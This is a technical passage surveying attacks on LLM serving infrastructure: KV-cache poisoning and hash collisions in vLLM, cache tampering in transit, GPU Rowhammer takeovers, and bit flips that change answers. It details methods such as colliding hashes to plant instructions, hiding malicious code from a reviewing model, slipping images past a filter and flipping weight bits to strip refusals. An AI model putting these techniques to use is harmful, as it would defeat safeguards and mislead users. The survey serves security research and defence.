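Prefix caching doesn't help when the same document appears after different text, as often happens in retrieval systems. Some servers therefore reuse a chunk's stored keys and values wherever the chunk appears in a prompt. These still reflect whatever came before the chunk the first time, so they are only approximately right for the new prompt. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that different preceding text changes the keys by about 50% and the values by about 25% on average. Systems such as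 CacheBlend and EPIC recompute some of the reused tokens, typically 10% to 20%, to recover the lost accuracy.

Caches also move between machines. In disaggregated serving, one machine runs prefill and sends the resulting cache to another, which runs decode. Other systems keep caches in a store that many machines can read. These arrangements can save a lot of computation. Qiao, Le and colleagues report in *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake* that a shared store let vLLM handle 3.8 times as much work from AI agents, whose requests repeat long stretches of text.

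### What a corrupted cache does to the answer

In two studies, researchers edited the cache of a model they were running themselves. The studies show what an attacker could do with write access, but not how an attacker would get it.

Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) tested a method they call History Swapping in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*. They asked four Qwen 3 models to explain how to make espresso. Partway through the answer, they overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache with keys and values that the same model had computed while explaining the life of a star. The model started writing about stars in 64 of the 324 combinations of model, timing, amount overwritten, layers and answer length they tested.

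All 64 successful tests overwrote every layer. Overwriting a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Judging from the numbers, about 108 of the tests overwrote every layer, which would put the success rate for that version of the attack at roughly 59%.

The results were hard to predict. In one set of tests with Qwen3-8B, after 25% of the cache was overwritten, the model kept writing about coffee for about 800 more tokens before switching to stars. Overwriting 50% made it repeat text such as "1000" until it reached the length limit. With 75% overwritten, it switched immediately but still included a table about espresso near the end. The study used only one pair of topics, so it is unclear whether an attacker could plant a specific false claim this way.

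Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, studied a cruder attack, which they call malicious token injection. They changed only the cached keys, by adding noise, setting them to zero or rotating them. A change δ to a key *k* shifts the attention score that a query *q* gives that token:

$$\frac{q \cdot (k+\delta)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

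The values remain intact, so the model has the same information but uses the wrong parts of it. On SQuAD, which requires finding an answer in a passage, the F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) fell from 77.4 to 7.2. Accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative fell by over 23%.

Milder changes often had no effect. Llama 2's accuracy on another test stayed at 60%, and AI agents completed as many tasks as before. Hossain and colleagues tried three defences on the test where accuracy had stayed the same, so the defences had no damage to prevent. They acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to reach the cache in a well-isolated service.

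### Two prompts with the same hash

The first attack open to ordinary users exploits weak hashes. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM 0.6.4, which used Python's built-in hash function for prefix caching. That function isn't designed to stop someone from deliberately finding a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash.

In their main demonstration, they ran Qwen2.5-7B with the published system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which includes the current date. They wrote a replacement for the 16-token block containing the date. They used twelve of its tokens to tell the model that a popular Python package had a different name, and chose the other four as filler to make the hash match. Finding the filler took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05.

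The attacker first sends the server a prompt containing the replacement block, and the server caches its keys and values. When another user's request arrives with the real system prompt, the hash matches and the server loads the attacker's version. The text of that user's prompt hasn't changed, but the model behaves as if it contained the attacker's instruction. A programmer who trusted the resulting code might install a malicious package.

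The attacker has to share a cache with the victim and know both the system prompt and the tokenizer. They also have to act before the server caches the real block, which is difficult on a busy service because the system prompt is nearly always in the cache. If the system prompt includes the date, however, the attacker can send a prompt shortly before midnight that collides with the next day's version. If the server doesn't discard the false block before midnight, that block could affect every user for the next 24 hours.

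This attacker can't choose activations freely, because the model computed every stored value from text. The attack has much the same effect as secretly rewriting 16 tokens of the system prompt. It still gives an ordinary customer an advantage, because they have no easier way to edit another customer's prompt.

Wu and colleagues also used collisions to hide material from models meant to check it. In a code-review test, they gave a malicious block the same hash as an earlier, harmless block in the same prompt. The server loaded the harmless block's keys and values instead of the malicious block's, so the reviewing model missed the malicious code. vLLM's image hashes covered the pixels but not the dimensions, so a distorted copy of a photo could have the same hash as the original. Wu and colleagues first sent a distorted, unrecognisable version of a dog photo, then the original. The server reused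 the cached result for the distorted version, so a model meant to block pictures of dogs let the original through.

They also attacked semantic caches, as did *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026). These caches return a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, so poisoning them changes the returned text rather than activations.

Better hashing fixes the prefix-cache problem. Wu and colleagues estimate that adding a secret random number to the hash would raise the cost of an attack to about $88 million. With SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, finding a collision would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. vLLM added both as options after Wu and colleagues reported the flaw. According to an older vLLM guide, *Automatic Prefix Caching*, SHA-256 adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or about 6 milliseconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens.

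The risk may remain in other software. Wu and colleagues reviewed seven serving programs with prefix caches and judged five to be open to collisions, though they tested the prefix attack only on vLLM. Two of the five used a fast hash called xxhash. vLLM's *Security* guide still lists xxhash as an option, so an operator who chose it for speed might weaken the protection.

Operators can also stop customers from sharing a cache. vLLM's *Prefix Caching* guide describes an optional "salt", a value that the server includes in the first block's hash. Only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's blocks. An operator could give each customer a secret salt, but the server would then have to recompute text that different customers have in common.

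### Shared documents with a hidden past

Reusing chunks regardless of position allows a second attack, HijackKV, which works even if hashes never collide. Zhang and colleagues published it in July 2026. The attacker chooses a document that other users are likely to include in their prompts, such as a company's FAQ page, and sends it to the server with a specially written prefix in front. The server stores the document's keys and values, which now reflect the prefix. When another user asks a question about the same document, the server reuses the stored keys and values. The prefix doesn't appear in the victim's prompt, so a filter that scans that prompt can't detect it.

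The attacker prepares the prefix on their own copy of a model. They choose a question and a false answer, then adjust the prefix until the model gives that answer using the stored document. In the main tests, the prefix was 32 tokens long. The researchers tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each on four question sets, two of them medical, and assumed that 30% of the victim's context came from the corrupted cache. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and how the server recomputed tokens.

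Recomputing more tokens weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to recompute. Without cache reuse, the model's accuracy was 73%.

| Share of reused tokens recomputed | Accuracy without an attack | Attacks that produced the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% |
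| 10% | 63–68% | 85–94% |
| 30% | 69–72% | 65–73% |
| 50% | 72–73% | 31–49% |

An operator who tested only for accuracy would have little reason to recompute more than 30%, although most attacks still work at that level. In a separate test, recomputing 80% reduced the attacks' success rate to 12% or 13%, but had about 3.5 times the overhead of recomputing 20%.

The attack also worked on models the attacker hadn't used to prepare the prefix, though less well. A prefix made with Llama-3.1-8B produced the chosen answer about 37% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker who can't optimise a prefix could instead write an instruction to give the false answer, which worked 17.5% of the time. A longer passage of misinformation worked 23.5% of the time.

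The attack has several practical obstacles:

- The service has to reuse chunks regardless of position and share them between customers.
- The document can't already be in the cache, which rules out many of the most popular ones.
- The server has to keep the corrupted version until a victim needs it.
- The victim has to ask roughly the question the attacker prepared for, although rewording it made little difference.

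Zhang and colleagues think moderately popular material, such as shared code files or internal documents, is the most realistic target. An attacker could check whether a document is already cached by timing the server's replies, but the check might add the document to the cache. The researchers ran all their experiments offline on their own machines, so they did not measure how often the attack would succeed against a busy service. They contacted the founders of a start-up that sells this kind of caching before publishing.

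The most reliable defence is to reuse chunks only within one customer's requests. For documents that everyone uses, the operator could compute the cache itself, with no user text before the document. Zhang and colleagues note that their attack is less applicable to retrieval systems that process each chunk separately this way. They also suggest recomputing some tokens and rejecting the cache if the result differs too much from the stored version. A suitable limit could be hard to set, because reuse already changes the keys by about half even without an attack.

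Ordinary prefix caching is secure only if the server compares the text itself or uses a hash that attackers can't make collide. Otherwise, an attacker could produce a match without identical text from the start of the prompt.

### Caches in transit and in storage

Someone who can reach an operator's internal network or storage might be able to edit caches directly, as in History Swapping. Ganesh and colleagues name both as possible routes. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that services almost always send and store caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow replies too much.

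vLLM's documentation is open about the risk. Its security guide describes all communication between machines, including cache transfers, as "insecure by default" and tells operators to use an isolated network. vLLM doesn't encrypt cache transfers itself, so operators who need encryption have to add it with other software. PyTorch's distributed communication system, which vLLM uses for some of this traffic, has no authorisation step and accepts connections from anywhere.

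Shared storage creates a longer-lasting risk. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies caches from the graphics processor to ordinary memory, and from there to files, online storage or other machines. In September 2026, it could already serve any vLLM machines connected to the same storage folder without further configuration. Each file's name comes from the tokens it represents, not from the keys and values inside it. If someone replaced the keys and values, the name would still be correct, and every machine that looked up the same text would load the altered version. Ozeri and colleagues don't describe any check that would catch this.

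The system also accepts storage plugins from other developers and gives them direct access to the memory holding the caches. A malicious plugin could presumably alter caches as it saved or loaded them, but the operator would have to install it first, as with steering plugins.

The published security flaw closest to this kind of tampering is CVE-2025-47277, from May 2025. It affected PyNcclPipe, one of vLLM's methods for transferring caches, in versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* entry, the developers meant the connection to be reachable only from a private network, but part of it accepted connections on every network the machine had joined. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* page describes the result as unauthorised access to KV caches. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) entry adds that an attacker could send malicious data and take control of the server. An attacker who controlled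 the server would have little reason to edit the cache.

An intruder on the internal network may have easy alternatives to tampering with the cache. vLLM's security guide lists commands that work without a password even when the operator has set one for ordinary requests, including one that updates the model's weights. An attacker who can send that command can change every future answer without finding the right cache block for a particular conversation. Cache tampering is more useful to someone who can write to the storage folder but can't reach the servers, such as a contractor with access to a shared disk.

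None of these studies shows anyone altering a cache in transit between production machines or in a live service's store. Ganesh and colleagues edited caches in their own test program, and Luo and colleagues used stolen caches only to reconstruct prompts. The risk is plausible because caches are often sent unprotected and altered caches can change answers, but researchers have demonstrated these two facts only separately.

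Operators can reduce the risk by isolating the network and limiting who can write to the store. They could also attach an authentication tag to each block, as some split-inference systems do with their messages. The tags would reveal changes made in transit or on disk without the need to encrypt the whole cache, but they wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the prefill machine.

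## Can an attacker flip bits in a shared GPU's memory?

On some graphics cards, a program with no special rights can flip bits in another program's memory through an electrical effect called Rowhammer. In 2026, researchers used such flips to take over the card and then the computer containing it. They succeeded only on workstation and consumer cards. Nobody has published a working attack on the high-bandwidth memory of data-centre accelerators such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100.

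The attacker has to run their own code on the GPU, so a customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model can't attempt these attacks.

### How Rowhammer works

A graphics card's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, which makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak a little charge. If a program activates one row often enough, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes. The program never accesses that neighbouring row, so the usual limits on which memory it can use don't prevent this.

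Cells also leak charge on their own, so GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, recharges every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. The attacker has to fit enough row activations into that window to flip a bit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests of ordinary computer memory in which the number needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3 chips to 10,000 in the newer DDR4.

Memory makers added a defence called Target Row Refresh. The chip detects rows that are activated unusually often and recharges their neighbours early. But it can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to overload it.

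### Why were graphics cards harder to attack?

Researchers had been attacking ordinary computer memory this way for about a decade before anyone succeeded on a separate graphics card. One obstacle was that NVIDIA doesn't publish how its cards map memory addresses to banks and rows, and even an administrator can't look up the physical addresses.

Reads from graphics memory are also slow, taking about 300 nanoseconds, roughly four times as long as on an ordinary processor. A simple attack program can therefore activate rows only about 100,000 times before the chip recharges them. Dividing these activations among one row beside the target and 23 decoy rows gives each about 4,200. Later tests on the same model of card found that even its weakest cells needed about 12,300 row activations to flip.

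Lin and colleagues attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, with error correction switched off. They worked out the memory layout by timing reads, which take longer when they switch between rows in the same bank. They then ran many threads in parallel, which raised the total to nearly 500,000 row activations, close to the hardware's limit. An ordinary user's program flipped eight bits across four banks. The flips could damage image classifiers whose weights were stored in the affected locations, but the attacker had little choice over what changed.

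### From one flipped bit to the whole computer

Three attacks announced in April 2026 used bit flips to get around a graphics card's memory protection. The card keeps page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory. If an attacker flips the right bit in one of their own program's entries, that entry can point to another page table. The attacker can then rewrite that table to give their program access to any memory on the card.

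The next obstacle is the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used an ordinary user's program on an A6000 to gain read and write access to all the memory of both the card and the computer, with the IOMMU off. They also found bit flips on nearly all the A6000s among the 25 cards they tested, so the first result wasn't due to one faulty card.

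In *GeForge*, Wan describes corrupting the page directory, which points to the page tables. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. The GeForge attack gave a root shell, which means full administrator control of the computer. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the attack required the IOMMU to be off.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) obtained a root shell with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's driver runs on the main processor with full privileges and trusts some data that the card writes. An attacker who controlled the card could corrupt this data to make the driver overwrite protected memory. The IOMMU didn't stop this because the card is supposed to write that data.

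University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the whole GPUBreach compromise takes under 20 seconds, but that figure seems to cover only the final stage. In later tests with the original GPUHammer access pattern, that stage took about 18 seconds on an A6000, while finding a suitable bit to flip took more than 20 hours.

### What full memory access means for activations

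An attacker with this access can write any numbers over another program's weights or KV cache, so they can change activations without relying on a lucky bit flip. Hidden states are harder to target because the server discards them quickly, but the attacker can instead change the code that computes them. Lin and colleagues altered one instruction in the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices, and image models' accuracy fell from as high as 80% to zero. They also copied a language model's weights out of the card's memory, but did not demonstrate rewriting a language model's activations.

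An attacker with a root shell has even less need to tamper with activations. An attacker who can access only the GPU's memory has fewer options, but might still prefer to make a lasting change to the weights.

### GPUThor

In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, greatly increased the number of flips. Earlier attacks activated the important rows about as often as the decoys. GPUHammer activated the row beside its target once between refresh commands, which arrive every 1.9 microseconds. In 32 milliseconds this gives

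32 ms / 1.9 µs ≈ 16,800 activations.

The weakest cells on the four cards tested needed 12,300 to 15,800 row activations to flip, so GPUHammer barely exceeded the minimum. GPUThor averages 6.6 activations between refresh commands, or about 110,000 per refresh window. It had to prevent the card from merging repeated requests for the same row, and it found that Target Row Refresh acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed.

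With error correction off, GPUThor produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, with the highest rate on the RTX A5000. For comparison, the strongest published attack on DDR4 reached about 550,000. The full takeover of an A6000, including the search for a usable flip, took 1.1 minutes instead of 21.9 hours.

The table compares the five attacks, all of which start from an ordinary user's program. The flip rates come from GPUThor's comparison, but Hu and colleagues report a higher rate for their own attack, around 2,000 flips per gigabyte.

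| Attack | Cards | Flips per GB on the A6000 | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Damaged image classifiers |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Access to all memory on the card and computer, with the IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | Root shell, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Root shell, with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Root shell on the A6000, with the IOMMU and error correction on |

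### What does error correction miss?

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the card check its data. On these cards, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. GDDR6 cards normally come with ECC switched off.

Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. What happens next depends on how many bits in that group are wrong:

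- If one bit is wrong, ECC repairs it and the program continues.
- If two are wrong, ECC detects the error but can't repair it. The card stops every program and needs a reset.
- If three are wrong, the pattern can look like a single error. ECC may then change a fourth, correct bit and record a successful repair.

The attacker therefore needs several flips within the same 16 bytes. If *n* flips land at random in a bank with *N* such groups, the expected number of pairs is about

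$$\frac{n^2}{2N}$$

A bank on the A5000 has about 4.2 million groups, so GPUThor's average of 23,597 flips per bank should produce about 66 pairs. The researchers found an average of 76.5. GPUHammer's two flips per bank on the A6000, whose banks are twice as large, would give one pair in roughly four million banks. That is why ECC stopped the earlier attacks and why a large increase in flips was enough to get past it.

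The researchers tested GPUThor with ECC enabled only on their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them enable it. The flips on the rented cards suggest that ECC would sometimes fail there too, especially on the A5000, which had two groups with three flips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly reports that the attack defeated ECC on all four cards.

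On the A6000, hammering four banks with ECC on caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one silent triple error. The silent error and 26 of the detected errors were in positions that allowed a takeover. An attacker can use a detected error because the card keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds after detecting it, which is long enough to gain root access if the IOMMU is off. With the IOMMU on, the researchers needed the silent error.

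Finding usable flips for the takeover without crashing the card took about four days, but the final attack took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that no other customer was using the card, which made its memory layout predictable.

Crashing the card is much easier than silently tampering with its memory. The A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour. If each recovery took 18 minutes, as cloud repair data suggest, the machine would be unavailable about 5.5 hours a day. An attacker who only wants to stop someone else's model from working doesn't need to know where its activations are. Switching ECC off would avoid these crashes but make silent tampering far easier.

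### Which cards are affected?

GDDR6 is the only type of graphics memory in which these attacks have flipped bits, and not every GDDR6 card is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on 1 GB of memory in each of several other card models and found no flips.

| Memory | Cards without flips in the GPUThor tests |
|---|---|
| GDDR6, same generation as the vulnerable cards | A10, RTX 3080 Mobile |
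| GDDR6, next generation | L4, L40, RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | A30 |

Tom's Hardware reports that researchers also tried and failed to compromise cards with GDDR7, a newer type of memory. None of these results proves that a card is safe. The A6000 looked highly resistant in 2025, when researchers had found only eight bit flips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters most for large language models because the main data-centre accelerators use it. The A30 is the only HBM card in the GPUThor tests. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory work in which Rowhammer flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 row activations. That work used special test equipment connected to the memory, and no one has shown the same thing with a program running on an accelerator.

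The GPUThor researchers haven't flipped any bits on an A100, although some news reports suggested that their attack could take one over. They say a takeover could work if an attacker managed to cause a suitable triple error, because the A100's ECC can't reliably detect three wrong bits either. Newer HBM3 and GDDR7 chips also correct errors inside the chip, but attacks on ordinary DDR5 memory have already overcome a similar feature.

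Bit-flip attacks on ordinary computer memory are older and better established than those on GPU memory. Servers that move part of the KV cache into ordinary memory to save space may expose it to these older attacks, even if their accelerators are safe.

### Do strangers share graphics cards?

To corrupt someone else's data directly, an attacker must run a program on the same card as the victim's. Lin and colleagues point to tools, including one from Google's cloud service, that let several users' programs take turns on one card. But a company may use such tools only to divide a card among its own staff. The Toronto researchers ran their cloud experiments inside virtual machines they controlled, so their results don't show that a large cloud provider would place two unrelated customers on the same vulnerable card.

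Whether an attack works also depends on how the GPU is shared. Lin and colleagues found that GPUBreach doesn't work when several virtual graphics cards take turns on one physical card, because that set-up disables a memory feature the attack needs. They don't know whether it works when NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card into separate partitions. Multi-Instance GPU is mainly available on data-centre cards with HBM, where nobody has yet produced the bit flips the attack needs.

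A customer who rents a whole virtual machine with its own GPU has less to gain from these attacks. They usually have root access to that virtual machine already, and that wouldn't by itself give them control of the provider's other machines. The attacks are more useful where people can run code on a GPU but aren't supposed to control the computer, such as on a university cluster or a company server that runs each user's programs in separate containers.

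A downloaded program could also use Rowhammer to gain root access on a personal workstation. But if the program runs under the same account as the victim's model, it can probably alter the model's files without Rowhammer.

### How have NVIDIA and the clouds responded?

TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that after GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to enable ECC. This was sound advice at the time, but Lin and colleagues later found two cloud providers offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

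OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises the guidance NVIDIA issued in August 2026. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. It suggests data-centre products where customers need more assurance. OSG warns that a driver update alone won't fully solve the problem.

NVIDIA says in its guidance that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host computer. That fits GDDRHammer and GeForge, but GPUBreach and GPUThor's silent-error attack both succeeded with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA could close GPUBreach's route to the host by making the driver check the data it receives from the card, but the attacker would still control the card's memory, including any model stored there.

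Monitoring should catch many attacks because hammering usually causes a burst of corrected errors. But Lin and colleagues found that the error counter largely stops counting after a few thousand errors, and that a silent triple error doesn't trigger the card's procedure for retiring damaged rows. An operator who waits for a crash could miss these silent errors, which are the most serious case.

The cloud companies have said little publicly. The GPUBreach researchers informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Google paid them a $600 reward. heise online compares this with the $43,000 Google sometimes pays for serious flaws in its Chrome browser, and concludes that Google doesn't see much danger. The reward might also be small because the attack has little effect on Google's own service.

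The most reliable precaution available now is to avoid running programs from people who don't trust each other on the same card. This costs more because some cards will sit partly idle. Future memory could count how often each row is activated and recharge the neighbouring rows before their bits flip, but owners can't add this to existing cards.

### Faults that need physical access

Attackers can also cause errors by disturbing a chip's electronics. Briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage can make it compute a wrong result. The attacker usually has to attach wires to the circuit board to do this, although some chips let an administrator change the voltage through software. An electromagnetic pulse can have a similar effect, but the attacker has to hold a small coil very close to the chip. A laser can target a smaller area, but only once the attacker has exposed the silicon.

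A remote customer can't do any of this to a server in a locked data centre. A technician could, but would have to get past the server's cooling equipment and would probably find it easier to tamper with the storage or software. Physical faults are more plausible on a device that an attacker can take away and open, such as a robot or camera that runs its own model.

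## What do bit flips do to a running language model?

A single flipped bit can turn a language model's answers into gibberish, change a few words, or have no effect. The result depends on which data the bit belongs to and how much the flip changes the stored number. Researchers have used real flips to alter model weights and the table that a server uses to find its KV cache. Most of the evidence about flips in the cache itself comes from software simulations.

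How long the data stays in memory also matters, because it limits how many answers one flip can affect and how much time the attacker has to cause it. Weights stay until the operator reloads the model, while cached keys and values last for one request or longer. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) cites records from a large cloud provider in which 99% of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but blocks holding system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours.

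Hidden states disappear almost at once. *RPEG* (2026) notes that only one layer's intermediate values are in memory at a time while a model generates text. In *CacheTrap* (2025), Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on an RTX A6000 and found that it took about 226 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt. With 32 layers, that gives each layer roughly

226 / 32 ≈ 7 milliseconds.

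Causing one flip on the same card took 23 to 32 milliseconds, so an attacker could probably hit a particular hidden state only by luck. If they did, the effect could still persist in the keys and values computed from it.

| Target | How long it stays in memory | Which answers a flip can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the operator reloads the model | All of them |
| Cached keys and values | One request, or hours for a shared system prompt | Those that use the same cached block |
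| Block-table entry | While its request is active | Usually one |
| Hidden state | Milliseconds | Usually one |

### Why the position of the bit matters

A 16-bit number in the common FP16 format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. The exponent sets the scale, like the power of ten in scientific notation, and the mantissa holds the digits. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, give the example of −0.1094, which a computer stores as

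−1.75 × 2⁻⁴.

In the 16-bit floating-point format FP16, flipping one mantissa bit can change −1.75 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.109, to −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.117. Flipping the highest exponent bit instead changes it to −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168, which is more than 65,000 times larger in magnitude.

Many models use the BF16 format, which has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit would turn −0.109375 into −1.75 × 2¹²⁴, about −3.7 × 10³⁷. Values that large can make later calculations overflow.

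Random bit flips usually do little harm. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that memory faults in the KV cache lowered accuracy by only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, and that the cache was generally more resilient than the weights. But some layers were more sensitive than others. One model scored 82.5% with faults in layer 8 and 73.3% with faults in layer 9. An attacker who wants a particular result therefore has to choose carefully which bit to flip.

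### Flips in the weights

Coalson and colleagues removed models' refusals by flipping between 5 and 25 bits in their weights. They searched for these bits on their own copy of each model, using gradients to find the most influential weights. They kept the flip that made harmful answers most likely without much damage to ordinary answers, then searched for the next one with that flip in place. Choosing all the flips at once didn't work, because flips that help separately can interfere with each other. About 95% of the chosen flips were in the two highest exponent bits.

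After bit flips made in software, ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters complied with 80% to 98% of harmful requests, up from an average of 9%. Their accuracy on ordinary tests fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, which an operator could easily miss.

They then used Rowhammer on an A6000 with error correction off. They found ten places in the card's memory where they could cause a flip, but only two could be used to change the highest exponent bit. Two were enough because the server in their scenario moves a model out of the card's memory when another program needs the space. The attacker could flip a bit in one weight, force the server to move the model out, get a different weight placed in the same faulty memory cell, and repeat. After 19 to 25 flips, five models complied with 69% to 91% of harmful requests.

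Bit flips in memory last until the operator reloads the model. A hash of the model file wouldn't reveal them, because the file on disk stays the same. The attacker may not need the model's exact weights. Flips chosen using an earlier training stage of Tulu 3, an open model, made the finished version comply with 70% of harmful requests, but flips transferred poorly between models with different training.

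An attacker needs less knowledge to simply break a model. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) located sensitive weights using only a public model with the same architecture as the target. Flipping one bit in a version of Llama-2-7B with 4-bit weights cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the same as guessing.

An attacker who can flip bits this precisely on an A6000 could instead target the card's page tables, as in the takeovers described earlier. Flipping bits in the model's weights is more useful when the operator has blocked that attack.

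### One flip in one request's cache

Al Nahian and colleagues forced a model to give a chosen answer by flipping one bit in its KV cache. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions or sort questions into categories. They assumed the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its fine-tuned weights or training data.

The attack changes a value vector of the prompt's last token, which strongly influences the first token of the answer. To find the right number in that vector, the attacker runs a public version of the model on 100 sample questions and looks for numbers that are consistently large in the most sensitive layers. The attacker then flips a bit in each one and checks which answer the model gives. The same locations worked on the fine-tuned models. In every test, one flip produced the chosen answer at least 97%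 of the time.

This flip affects only one request and leaves no trace in the weights or the prompt, but the attacker has to repeat it for every answer they want to change. The tests covered only tasks with four to six possible answers. The flip might therefore be useful against a model that approves or rejects applications, but the results don't show that one flip could make a chatbot write a chosen sentence.

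The evidence from real hardware is weak. Al Nahian and colleagues report complete success on an A6000, but their attack needs to flip the highest exponent bit of an FP16 value, and the flip they say they reproduced was at bit 0 of a byte, which is a mantissa bit in either byte order. They also call the highest exponent bit "bit 15", which is the sign bit in FP16. Wang and colleagues credit them with finding harmful flips in the cache and separately reproducing an earlier Rowhammer test, not with combining the two.

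### Flips in a shared system prompt

With prefix caching, one bit flip in a shared block can affect many people. Yamamoto and Matsuura examined this risk in two studies, published in April and November 2026, by simulating the flips in software.

In the April study, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura used vLLM to serve Qwen3-8B with a system prompt of about 103 tokens. They flipped one bit of a randomly chosen value in the six KV-cache blocks that all requests shared, then compared the model's answers to the same requests before and after the flip. The model always picked its most likely next token and gave identical answers when they changed nothing, so any difference came from the flip.

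They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions. The table gives four of the positions.

| Flipped bit | Answers that changed | Trials that ended in gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 20% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 43% | 0 of 150 |
| Sign bit | 46% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest exponent bit | 92% | 127 of 150 |

At 13 of the 16 positions, only one trial in 1,950 ended in gibberish. The changed answers usually read normally. In one, the model suggested "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as an example of an atom's name.

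The corruption affected only requests that used the damaged block. In 120 further trials, requests with a different system prompt all received the same answers as before. For requests that used the block, the effect showed no sign of fading over the next 100, so the number of altered answers keeps growing for as long as the block stays cached.

### How often does a changed answer become a wrong one?

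The April study counted an answer as changed if even one token differed, so its count is a poor measure of harm. In November, Yamamoto and Matsuura repeated the experiment with tasks that have right and wrong answers. They flipped either the highest mantissa bit or the sign bit, at 30 random places. The table gives the results of the mantissa flips for questions that the model had answered correctly before the flip. The results of the sign flips were similar.

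| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The difference probably depends largely on the form of the answer. A program can be written in many correct ways, but most changes to a one- or two-word trivia answer make it wrong. Out of 10,000 requests that the model would otherwise get right, one flip would spoil about 29 programs, 380 reasoning answers or 31 trivia answers.

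These figures somewhat overstate the harm. Grouping the requests into different batches made 1.5% of the reasoning answers wrong even without a bit flip. In 46% of the harmful reasoning cases, the model never closed the tag that marked its answer, which a simple format check would catch. The automatic scoring also rejected some trivia answers that were right but worded differently. The researchers themselves judged 47% of the trivia changes harmful, compared with 59% under automatic scoring.

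The damage fell mainly on questions that the model already got wrong some of the time. Yamamoto and Matsuura identified these by having the model answer each question 16 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Only 11% of the trivia questions received any wrong answers, but they accounted for all of the harm. The damage would therefore look like the model's ordinary mistakes to an operator watching the outputs.

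The system prompt also told the model to refuse medical questions. In 12 of 2,670 tests of the mantissa bit, the model refused but then made a medical claim, such as that redness can indicate an infection needing treatment. All 12 came from the same two questions, so the rate isn't reliable.

An attacker can't choose which answers go wrong or what the wrong answers will contain. The attacker also has to place the flip in a shared block that will stay cached for a long time, and nobody has demonstrated this on real hardware. The attack is better suited to quietly reducing a service's reliability than to deceiving a particular person.

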